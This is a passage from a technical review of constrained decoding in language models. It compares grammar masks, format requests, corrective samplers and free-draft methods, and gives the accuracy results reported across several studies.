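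In one small test of substitution, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only ten alternatives, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". All four models lost some accuracy but kept most of it, which Nguyen and colleagues consider promising for filtering prohibited content. However, the loss shows that substitution can reduce accuracy even when the answer is one word long and the permitted words have nearly the right meaning.

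### Blaming the request

Many models reason worse when they answer in JSON, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the request for the format. They argue that the request shortens or redirects the model's visible reasoning before the mask blocks any tokens. A model that would have worked through a problem in several paragraphs may put two brief sentences in a field labelled "reasoning". Since the model does part of its reasoning by writing, leaving out a step can change the answer.

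A constraint that changes how a model answers doesn't always make the answer worse. In one set of experiments, a model tended to begin its unconstrained answers to logic puzzles with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues. Early mistakes in the table spread to the rest of the solution. When asked for JSON with a field for reasoning, the model took the clues in order and did better. The effect of a format therefore depends on how the model would have approached the problem without it.

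On this view, the mask mostly enforces a format that the model is already trying to follow, so a better sampler would have little to correct. If so, a request for JSON should also do less harm to a model that reasons in a separate trace first, because it does most of its reasoning before it starts writing JSON.

Fan (2026) proposes in *Capacity, Not Format* that formatting competes with the task for a model's limited capacity. To write valid JSON, a model must track open brackets, field order, value types and which quotation marks need escaping, all in the same process that produces its reasoning. A model can manage both when the problem is easy for it, but near the limit of its ability it may skip steps or make arithmetic mistakes. Formatting also uses tokens, so a model with a fixed token limit can run out before it reaches an answer.

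If the capacity account is right, formatting should reduce accuracy most on problems the model can only just solve, and little on easy problems or ones it would get wrong anyway. The loss should grow as the format becomes more elaborate. Fan treats a format with room only for the answer as a separate case, because it prevents visible reasoning altogether instead of competing with it.

Nobody can observe spare capacity directly, which weakens this account. The same format can affect two models very differently even when their accuracy on a set of problems is almost the same, and it would be circular to infer that one had more spare capacity because it performed better under that format. Fan tries to avoid this circularity by estimating capacity from other evidence, such as a model's accuracy on different tasks and the number of tokens it needs to solve the same problems. These proxies are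 reasonable, but Fan could not inspect the internal activity of the commercial models, so the competition for capacity remains a hypothesis.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a model that writes out all its reasoning inside the JSON. It should do as well as it does in free prose if shortened reasoning is the whole problem, but somewhat worse if formatting takes up capacity. Longer instructions could also lower performance, so Fan included a prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON prompt but let the model answer in ordinary prose.

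Letting the model reason freely before it writes any JSON should help on either account. It should also help if Reddy and colleagues are right that forced tokens distort the answer, because a free draft makes the required format more probable. Its success therefore can't show which explanation is correct. Evidence for the capacity account doesn't show that the mask is harmless either, since Fan tested prompts and the structured-output modes of commercial services but no grammar-based masks. A mask doesn't change the model's own computation at each step, so there is no obvious reason to expect that using one to check brackets would free any capacity.

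## The case that better sampling or a free draft removes the harm

Many researchers who build constrained-decoding tools accept that masking can damage a text, but they blame how software enforces the constraint and think a better method would avoid the damage. Some have designed samplers that enforce the constraint from the first token and try to sample from the model's exact distribution conditioned on that constraint. Others let the model write freely first and apply the mask only to the answer.

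### Learning where the dead ends are

Discarding every text that breaks the constraint is exact but can be very slow. When Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 500 test files for the SQLite database program, only 2 satisfied their grammar.

Park and colleagues designed a method called ASAp that uses the failures. It starts out like masking, by assuming that every permitted opening will lead to a valid text. As it writes each text, it records how much probability the grammar ruled out, and it lowers the estimated chance of success for the openings that led to those exclusions.

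In the earlier example, the model chooses opening A 90% of the time, although only 1% of A's continuations are permitted, compared with 90% for opening B. Suppose the mask removes the forbidden continuations at the next step. After writing one text that opens with A, ASAp has corrected its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, but its estimate for B is still 1. The chance that the next text opens with A is then 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. Once ASAp has also written a text that opens with B, the chance settles at the exact answer, about 9%.

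Real texts have far more than two openings. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must run into each error before it can subtract it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from exact conditioning than samples from plain masking. *The Parser Already Knows* reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full grammar for SQL, the database query language. It also describes a faster correction called SHIM, a small model trained once in advance, which took 3 to 4 seconds.

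### Replacing one text with another

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for sampling from distributions too complicated to sample directly. The software first writes a complete text under the mask. It then picks a position, deletes everything after it, and has the model rewrite the rest, again under the mask. It repeats this rewriting a set number of times, each time either switching to the new text or keeping the old one.

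A formula sets the probability of switching so that, in the long run, each text appears as often as it would under exact conditioning. The formula uses only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, so the total probability of all permitted texts, which is impractical to compute, cancels out.

In the simplest version, called "restart", the software discards the whole text each time. Masking inflates a text's probability by dividing it by the product of its allowed masses, and the switching rule undoes this:

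probability of switching = product for the new text ÷ product for the old text (or 1, if that is smaller)

For texts that open with A in the example, the product is 0.01, and for those that open with B it is 0.9. If the current text opens with A and the new one with B, the software always switches. If the current text opens with B and the new one with A, it switches only one time in 90. The share of texts that open with A therefore falls with each round:

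| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share opening with A | 90% | 81% | 34% | 17% | 9% |

Progress is slow because masking produces a text that opens with B only one time in ten, and each round requires a full generation. A good opening with a probability of one in a thousand would typically take a thousand rounds to appear.

Ten rounds were enough to help on real tasks. On a set of program-synthesis problems, the restart version's estimated divergence from exact conditioning was about a fifth of masking's. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues then used the generated files for fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to expose bugs. They gave a fuzzer 100 starting files from each method and ran it for an hour. It reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code with files from masking and 33.7% with files from ten rounds of the new method. For a library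 that reads XML files, coverage rose from 10.7% to 12.8%. Two rounds gave almost no improvement over masking.

The best files for fuzzing came from a version that was more likely to rewrite from points where the model was uncertain, even though the restart version came closer to exact conditioning. The differences were small, but they suggest that the most faithful sample isn't always the most useful. Fuzzing also rewards variety, so these results are weak evidence about whether a single answer would be better.

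### Growing several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo works on many partial texts in parallel, so it can abandon a bad one before finishing it. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it to enforce constraints on language models. Each partial text, or particle, carries a weight. At every step, the software samples a token for each particle from those the constraint allows, then multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens before masking. When the weights become too uneven, it resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy those with high weights and drop those with low ones.

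With ten particles in the A and B example, typically nine open with A and one with B. At the next step, each A particle's weight drops to 0.01 and the B particle's to 0.9. The A particles then hold 0.09 of a total weight of 0.99, or 9%, as exact conditioning requires. But about 35% of the time, no particle opens with B, so all the weights are equal and redrawing changes nothing.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a dead end that this method can escape. If no word may be longer than five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. It then has almost no sensible way to continue, so the total probability of the allowed tokens collapses, and the software will probably replace that particle with a copy of a better one.

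Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested the method with ten particles, mostly on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. When they only reweighted finished texts to correct the masking bias, accuracy on database queries rose from 55.9% to 59.7%. The average drug-likeness of generated molecules, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.23. Accuracy at translating a robot's goal into a formal planning language stayed at about 8%. They conclude that masking may cause less bias in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

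Their full system did much better, with 41.9% on planning goals and an average of 0.58 for molecules. But it also ran checks that the mask did not include, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reached the stated goal. Much of the gain therefore comes from the extra information these checks provided, rather than from avoiding the damage done by masking.

The same experiments help explain why the correction worked for database queries but not for planning goals. Loula and colleagues estimated each answer's probability under exact conditioning on the grammar alone, and compared it with whether the answer was right. The correlation was 0.81 for database queries but only 0.14 for planning goals. Sampling more faithfully from the model's distribution helps little when the probabilities are only weakly related to correctness.

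### Checking fewer tokens

A mask can be slow because the software may have to check more than 100,000 tokens at every step. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive rejection sampling, which draws one token and checks only that one. If the token is forbidden, the software excludes it and draws again from the rest, which gives the same probabilities as a mask. On a pattern-matching task, adaptive rejection sampling took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary.

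Sequential Monte Carlo needs the allowed mass, which this shortcut doesn't calculate. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw until they find a second permitted token:

estimated allowed mass = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) ÷ (1 + total number of rejections)

In the earlier example about the capital of France, "The" had a probability of 0.50 and the mask would have forbidden it. Suppose the software draws "The", rejects it, and then draws "Paris" twice. The estimate is (1 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.25. If it draws "Paris" twice with no rejections, the estimate is 1. Individual estimates are rough, but the correction only requires that they average out to the true value of 0.42, which they do.

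They compared single uncorrected texts with sets of five corrected particles, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models:

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Seconds, uncorrected | Seconds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 56.9% | 60.8% | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 78.1% | 90.3% | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Planning goals | 18.0% | 52.8% | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecules (score from 0 to 1) | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
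| Pattern matching | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Both methods enforced the same constraint, so this is a cleaner test of the correction than the full system of Loula and colleagues. The correction greatly improved results on planning goals. However, it did not improve results on molecules or patterns, the two tasks in which the checker rejected a token whenever no valid ending remained. In the other three tasks, the checker sometimes accepted an opening that had no valid ending. Part of the gain on those tasks came from making up for these mistakes, which a perfect mask would not have made.

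For database queries, the much simpler method of generating ten texts without constraints and discarding the invalid ones did almost as well as the corrected sampler. It reached 60.0% accuracy in 2.76 seconds, about half the corrected sampler's time. There is little need for a sophisticated sampler when a model usually follows the format without help.

### Deleting and rewriting

Backtracking takes less computation than running many particles because the software keeps a single text and rewrites only its last few tokens. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines backtracking with a verifier, a small network that predicts after each token whether the text so far can still be completed correctly. When the verifier rejects the text, the software deletes a fixed number of tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely choices,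 and then returns to ordinary sampling. A quota limits how often this can happen.

They first trained a small model to write strings of balanced brackets, 32 symbols long, and collected openings that it had gone on to complete incorrectly. Without backtracking, it completed 33% of these correctly. Deleting one symbol and trying again raised this only to 37%, but deleting eight raised it to 79%. The cause of an error often lay several symbols before the error, so a mask, which can only forbid the next token, would have left the cause in place.

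They then asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, to write test cases for a simple Python function, with up to 384 tokens per answer. With at most four deletions of four tokens each, 71.4% of the requested cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for ordinary sampling. The standard errors were 1.1 and 4.2 points, respectively, so the gain is uncertain. Backtracking at random gave 66.3%, which suggests that any benefit came from using the verifier to decide when to backtrack. Deleting ten tokens at a time lowered the score, perhaps because the model could make new mistakes in each rewrite.

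Backtracking added little computation, with at most sixteen rewritten tokens per answer and a quick check after each token. The baseline was ordinary unconstrained sampling, so the experiment doesn't show how much backtracking improves on masking. Botta and colleagues also prove that, like masking, checking each token against a verifier does not produce exact conditioning.

### Letting the model write first

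A free draft lets the model work out the answer before the mask applies. CRANE, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, prompts the model to put its formulas between double angle brackets. The model writes without restriction until it produces the opening brackets, which turn the mask on. The closing brackets turn it off. This can happen several times in one answer, so the mask also applies to formulas in intermediate steps.

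One of their problems is to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle when the first few hours are free. With a mask applied from the start, the model wrote a valid formula that gave the wrong price. When it reasoned freely, its formula used a function the format did not allow. With CRANE, its formula was valid and correct.

Across nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, CRANE scored 3 to 18 points higher than masking from the start on problems of this kind. It also scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning without a mask, because its mask prevented some malformed formulas. CRANE's answers were roughly 5 to 16 times as long as those masked from the start, mostly because they included reasoning, but at most 12% longer than those from free reasoning.

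In a second test, three models translated 203 reasoning problems into formal logic, and the grammar gave the masked models room to reason too by letting them write comments between the formulas. CRANE still beat masking by 3 to 7 points with answers of about the same length or shorter, so lack of room is a weaker explanation for the gap. The models may have reasoned less well in comments than in ordinary prose. Even so, masking beat free reasoning for all three models because it made far more of the formulas valid.

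Using a marker to turn on the mask can go wrong if the marker appears too early. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) call this premature triggering in *Thinking Before Constraining*. Their method, In-Writing, uses trigger tokens chosen to almost eliminate it. The model reasons and answers in a single call, and the mask applies only after the trigger. They report accuracy gains of up to 27% over free text on classification and reasoning tasks. That comparison shows the final mask can help, but it doesn't measure how much better the method is than masking from the start.

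Markers don't help when the whole output must follow the format from its first token, as in a call to another program, so Reddy and colleagues use two passes. The model first writes a free draft, then receives the question and the draft together and writes the final output under a mask. A smaller model can do the second pass. On grade-school mathematics, a pair of models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored about 91%, compared with 86% for a single masked model with 14 billion.

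In tests of six models on four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the draft raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. It helped every model on every set, by 1 to 25 points. Using the extra computation to generate more masked answers was less effective. On grade-school problems, a majority vote over thirteen masked answers reached 73% accuracy, while one draft followed by one masked answer reached 78%.

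But the draft did not remove all the harm. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues also measured how often the same models were right when they answered in free text:

| Parameters | Free text | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
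| 8 billion | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The draft recovered about three quarters of the loss for the two smallest models but only a third for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's result is puzzling because a model with the right answer in its draft only has to copy it into a JSON field. If the drafts were as good as the free answers, the 7-billion-parameter model lost nearly 19 points in copying or scoring. Mathematical notation may be part of the reason, since it often contains backslashes that must be doubled in JSON, and a mistake there could change a correct answer from the draft.

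### Longer texts

None of these methods has been tested on an essay or a report. Database queries, molecules and planning goals are short. CodeLlama's answers could be up to 384 tokens long, and CRANE's logic translations averaged between about 450 and 730. Reddy and colleagues came closest to ordinary prose, with summaries of up to 256 tokens. About 80% of the time, a model acting as judge preferred summaries condensed from a free draft to summaries written directly. But the constraint limited length and did not forbid any words, so the result may show only that editing a draft improves a summary.

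Approximating exact conditioning should become harder as texts grow longer. Loula and colleagues note that when software reweights only finished texts, the number of texts it needs rises exponentially with the divergence between masking and exact conditioning. A divergence of 10 requires roughly e^10, or about 22,000, texts. Resampling the partial texts, called particles, during generation reduces this number. In three of their four tasks, it matched or beat simple reweighting with a tenth as many particles. Their outputs were too short to show whether this advantage would last for thousands of tokens.

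A free draft avoids that problem but could create another when the constraint is a list of banned words. A draft of a story may contain those words, which would make the model more likely to repeat them on the second pass. The mask would then have to remove more probability than it would without a draft. Drafts have worked with JSON, where they make the required tokens more likely, but that success may not carry over to word bans.

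### When the loss begins in the prompt

Researchers who blame the prompt can object that no sampler will restore the accuracy a model loses when the prompt asks for JSON. Exact conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to permitted texts after that request. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems in free prose, but the request makes it reason so briefly that only half of its valid JSON answers are correct. Exact conditioning would then produce correct answers 50% of the time.

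This objection holds for every method that approximates exact conditioning. It is weaker against a free draft, because the software can keep the format out of the prompt until the draft is finished. Lee and colleagues also tested two-pass generation. CRANE falls in between, since its prompt still requires formulas inside markers but sets no format for the reasoning.

The importance of the objection depends on how much the prompt lowers accuracy. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, the prompt lowered it by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by far more. However, their scoring makes the mask look worse than it was, because without the mask they counted a correct answer even if the JSON was malformed. Their main comparison accepted only valid JSON. There, with the same kind of prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% without a mask and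 47.6% with one. Across all six models, the mask changed accuracy on this stricter measure by between −0.4 and +3.4 points.

Assuming the two experiments used equivalent prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model answered correctly 70.8% of the time without the mask, but about a third of those answers were in malformed JSON. The mask made every output valid, but it turned almost none of the malformed answers into ones that were both valid and correct.

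A better sampler might have removed the harm. If malformed JSON was no more common on easy problems than on hard ones, about 71% of the model's valid answers were correct, and exact conditioning would score about the same, well above both the mask and the free draft. Sampling again whenever the JSON was malformed could approach that score, with an average of about one and a half attempts per problem. But if the model tends to break the format on particular problems, such as those whose answers contain backslashes, new attempts would often fail in the same way, and the gain would be smaller. Running an exact-conditioning sampler on these mathematics problems with the JSON prompt unchanged would test this directly. The sampling studies used other tasks, and the main comparison by Reddy and colleagues covered prompting, masking and drafts but no such sampler.

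## How much accuracy a required format costs, and what causes the loss

A better sampler can recover only the accuracy that the mask removes, so its value depends on how much of the loss comes from the mask rather than the prompt. Attempts to separate the two causes arose from a 2024 dispute.

### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with structured answers from five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. On reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics and joining the last letters of four names, the models usually did worst in "JSON mode", where the provider's software enforces valid JSON. Asking for JSON in the prompt usually did less harm, and converting a free-text answer into JSON afterwards did almost no harm. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, models in JSON mode often did as well as with free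 text, and sometimes better.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 answered the last-letter questions in JSON mode, it always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave an answer before working through the problem.

The same experiments showed large losses without a mask. GPT-3.5 solved 76% of the school mathematics problems in free text, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON of any shape, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Almost none of its JSON was malformed, so parsing errors do not explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% in free text to 23% in JSON. Parsing errors probably explain much of that drop, because Tam and colleagues report them in 60% of its JSON answers to these problems.

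In November 2024, .txt, a company that promotes constrained decoding, published Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for free text and for JSON mode were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, list any fields or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompt and added a worked example in the right format. Llama 3 8B then scored 73% without a mask and 77% with one, using the same prompt both times.

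That difference is about six of the 150 questions, so it is weak evidence that masks help. Kurt's mask also required an answer of exactly four letters, which gave the model information about the task as well as a format. The result is much stronger evidence against the original comparison, in which the same model scored below 10% in JSON mode and about 70% in free text.

Tam and colleagues had also tested OpenAI's newer schema mask on GPT-4o-mini. On all three reasoning tasks, the model scored 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher with the mask than with a plain request for JSON. Neither side had yet run matched prompts on more than a few models.

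### The same prompt, with and without a mask

Lee and colleagues ran that comparison in 2026 on ten models, with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The prompts described the format, showed examples of it, or did both, and the researchers ran each prompt without the mask and then with it. Correct answers counted even if the format was broken.

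The table gives average accuracy in free text and the change in percentage points under each condition. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, masks were available only for JSON.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
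| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The first six models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Testing them on three tasks in four formats gives 72 cases, of which 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the loss was already present with the prompt alone, and in 12 of those the mask had a significant effect too. In the other 3, the loss came from the mask alone. On average, requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

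The averages measure the mask's importance better than the count of significant cases does. With 200 to 500 questions per task, a loss of one or two points rarely reaches significance, so the count would miss most small but consistent losses from the mask. Measured by the averages, the mask accounts for nearly 30% of the combined loss.

The mask's share of the loss also varies by task. Averaged over the individual results for prompts with both a description and examples, the mask lowered accuracy by about 3 points in mathematics and about 1 point in each of the other tasks. It lowered the mathematics scores of all six open models, by an average of 2 to 4 points. Requesting the format without applying the mask had already lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

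The grammars may explain some of this loss. In mathematics, the mask lowered accuracy by about 5 points for XML, 4 for Markdown, 2 for JSON and 1 for LaTeX. The XML grammar did not allow "<" or ">" inside the reasoning or the answer, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way. The Markdown grammar stopped it from starting a line of its reasoning with "##", the usual mark for a subheading. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss from the mask to sampling bias, but no sampler could restore text that the grammar excludes, while a more permissive grammar might.

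Lee and colleagues' results differ sharply from those of Reddy and colleagues, who found that adding a JSON mask to an unchanged prompt lowered scores on competition mathematics by 9 to 28 points. Scoring may account for part of the gap. Lee and colleagues first used an automatic scorer that often missed correct answers inside structured output. When they replaced it with a language model that checked whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. A similar fault could have enlarged the losses that Reddy and colleagues measured, but we can't know by how much without rescoring their outputs. Reddy and colleagues also tested mostly smaller models.

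The design is also limited because it omits masks used without a format request, which can make the output incoherent. Requesting JSON makes the tokens the mask permits more likely, so the mask has less to remove. The 1.6-point figure therefore applies only when the prompt also requests the format.

### How a request for a format changes the answer

Asking for a format usually made answers shorter. Across about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were correct in free text were most likely to become wrong when their length changed the most, in either direction. At the extremes, more than 40% of them became wrong.

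Overall, 24.1% of answers that were correct in free text became wrong when the models were asked to use the format, and 25.9% became wrong when a mask was added to the request. These rates overstate the format's effect because the models answered each question once per condition with random sampling, and two free-text runs would also disagree on some questions. But randomness affects both rates, and their closeness supports the view that the mask changed little.

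Fan tested the rival idea that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity. On 100 difficult competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89% when it reasoned freely, 81% when told to write a detailed analysis in prose, and 53% when told to write the same analysis in JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 62%, 54% and 34% in the same conditions. Longer instructions therefore explain only a small part of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

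Much of Haiku's loss came from hitting the 2,048-token limit, which it did on 49% of its JSON answers. Nearly all of those answers were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose from 53% to 84%, about 5 points below free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini never hit the lower limit, and its accuracy rose only from 34% to 36% with the higher one.

GPT-4o-mini's results are also the best evidence that shorter answers don't fully explain the loss of accuracy. In one comparison, its accuracy was 26 points lower in JSON than in free text, even though its JSON answers were longer, averaging 852 tokens against 752. Its mathematical working could still have been shorter in JSON, because the schema also required it to restate the problem, list the known values and describe its approach.

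The size of the schema mattered a great deal. Fan compared four versions, all imposed by the prompt alone:

| Model | Free reasoning | Answer only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Full nested schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
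| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer reduced accuracy very little. This helps reconcile Fan's results with those of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics. They used a simple schema like this and allowed 8,192 tokens, while Fan's main test used a long nested schema and allowed a quarter as many tokens.

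GPT-4o's drop to 17% has a different cause. The answer-only schema left it no room to reason. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a function call, a structured instruction to another program, had a similar effect, reducing its accuracy from 60% to 10%.

One of Fan's results did not replicate. When Fan reran Sonnet with the full schema, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the free and simpler conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's servers. But a format effect would also lower scores in only the most demanding format, so it is doubtful that Sonnet can use the full schema without losing accuracy.

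### How much a free draft or a thinking phase recovers

Lee and colleagues tested two-pass generation in which the first pass doesn't mention a format. It was significantly more accurate than a single structured answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

Turning on the models' thinking mode, which produces a reasoning trace before the visible answer, helped in 43 of 72 comparisons and hurt in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points. The format request was in the prompt throughout, but it seems to have had little influence on the trace. Models wrote traces of similar length for a given problem whether or not they had to format the answer, and at most 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned formatting.

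Two-pass answers sometimes score higher than the original free text. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher after the second pass. Removing the format's harm therefore can't explain all of the average gain. The second pass may also have corrected mistakes or supplied a clear final answer where the draft had none.

Fan found a similar recovery with a single prompt that told the model to think first and format later. The prompt restored 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. Both explanations of the prompt's effect predict this recovery.

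### Counting malformed answers as wrong

Nguyen and colleagues also compared identical prompts with and without a mask, on ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, but they marked any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. On the last-letter task and a harder version with eight names, a mask that enforced only the format never lowered a model's average accuracy, and the gains ranged from zero to more than 60 points.

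The largest gains came from getting answers into a form the scorer could parse. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 0% to 87%, because the scorer could parse only 0.2% of its answers without the mask. Models that already wrote valid JSON gained much less. The scorer could parse 98% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers without the mask, and adding it raised the score only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

The mask also seems to have corrected the format of answers that would have been malformed without disturbing the reasoning. Without a mask, 59% of Llama 3 8B's answers to the school problems were readable, and about 72% of the readable ones were correct. With a mask, which also required a whole number, it solved 72% of all the problems. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was about 91% both among the readable answers without a mask and across all the problems with one.

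Reddy and colleagues found the opposite with their 14-billion-parameter model, where the mask turned almost none of the malformed answers into correct ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since an answer to a school problem is a plain number, while competition mathematics involves notation that is harder to write inside JSON.

Validity constraints, which restrict the answer to possible values, raised accuracy more consistently than format constraints alone. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on the last-letter task when it reasoned freely and then put its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON with a format mask left that score unchanged, but requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. Averaging the two kinds of gain would exaggerate how much enforcing JSON helps.

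The prompt can matter more than all of these effects. When Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 8B put its reasoning inside the JSON as well, it scored only 2% on the last-letter task with either kind of mask. In Kurt's earlier experiment, the same model scored 77% on the same task, also with a mask, a reasoning field and a four-letter limit. Kurt's prompt explained the task in detail and included a worked example, while Nguyen and colleagues' prompt gave only brief instructions and the names of the two fields. Other details differed too, but both experiments used a mask, so the mask can hardly explain the 75-point gap.

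But adding examples doesn't reliably help. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with masked JSON fell from 42% with no examples to 28% with four.

### Very small models

The strongest evidence against masks comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, which developers might run on a phone or laptop. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared prompting for JSON against applying a mask that allowed only a JSON object containing the answer. Across three models and five kinds of task, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

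Most of that drop comes from how answers are scored. If an answer must be both correct and in the required format to count, the loss shrinks from 8.7 points to 1. In two-step arithmetic, the models gave the right answer 32% of the time without the mask, but only 3% of their outputs were both right and valid, compared with 5% with the mask. The mask would therefore slightly help a developer who rejects malformed output, but one who can extract answers from malformed JSON would get many more right answers without it.

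Ray's calendar experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into JSON objects with fields such as date, time and duration. Every output was valid with or without a mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 failures under the mask, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a 180-minute meeting.

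A mask that permitted every valid object should have changed almost nothing here, because the unmasked model was already writing valid objects. The no-harm theorem therefore implies that something else differed. The mask may have required a particular field order or spacing style that the validity check ignored. The instructions may also have differed, since the prompt template that Ray prints doesn't list the required fields, yet every unmasked output used them correctly. A software fault is also possible.

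The same puzzle appears in Ray's object-tracking task. Without a mask, 98.7% of outputs were valid, so the mask should have altered very few, yet accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5% with it. These results show that a masking system can seriously reduce accuracy, but not that removing invalid tokens caused the loss.

The mask didn't hurt every small model. It made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate, because that model had done so badly when asked for JSON without the mask. SmolLM2's accuracy with the mask also changed when Ray switched to a different program for running models, while the results for two Qwen models stayed about the same.

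Schall and de Melo (2025) found a related pattern in eleven models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, often improved under a mask. Models trained further to follow instructions (instruction-tuned models) frequently got worse at generating text, though their classification accuracy held steady. One likely reason is that base models often ignore a requested format, so a mask corrects more errors. Instruction-tuned models have learned a typical way of answering, and Schall and de Melo found that masks push models away from such natural patterns into wording to which they assign lower probability.

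### Choosing a tool, or none

The tool-call experiment by Janghoon Lee covers a case that Lee and colleagues excluded from their conclusion. It used Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and 200 requests, in English and Korean, for which none of the listed tools was suitable. The table shows how the share of correct "None" replies changed, in percentage points, compared with free text:

| Model and language | Stop after one line | Adding the mask | Both together |
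|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6 billion, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7 billion, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7 billion, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4 billion, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 4 billion, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

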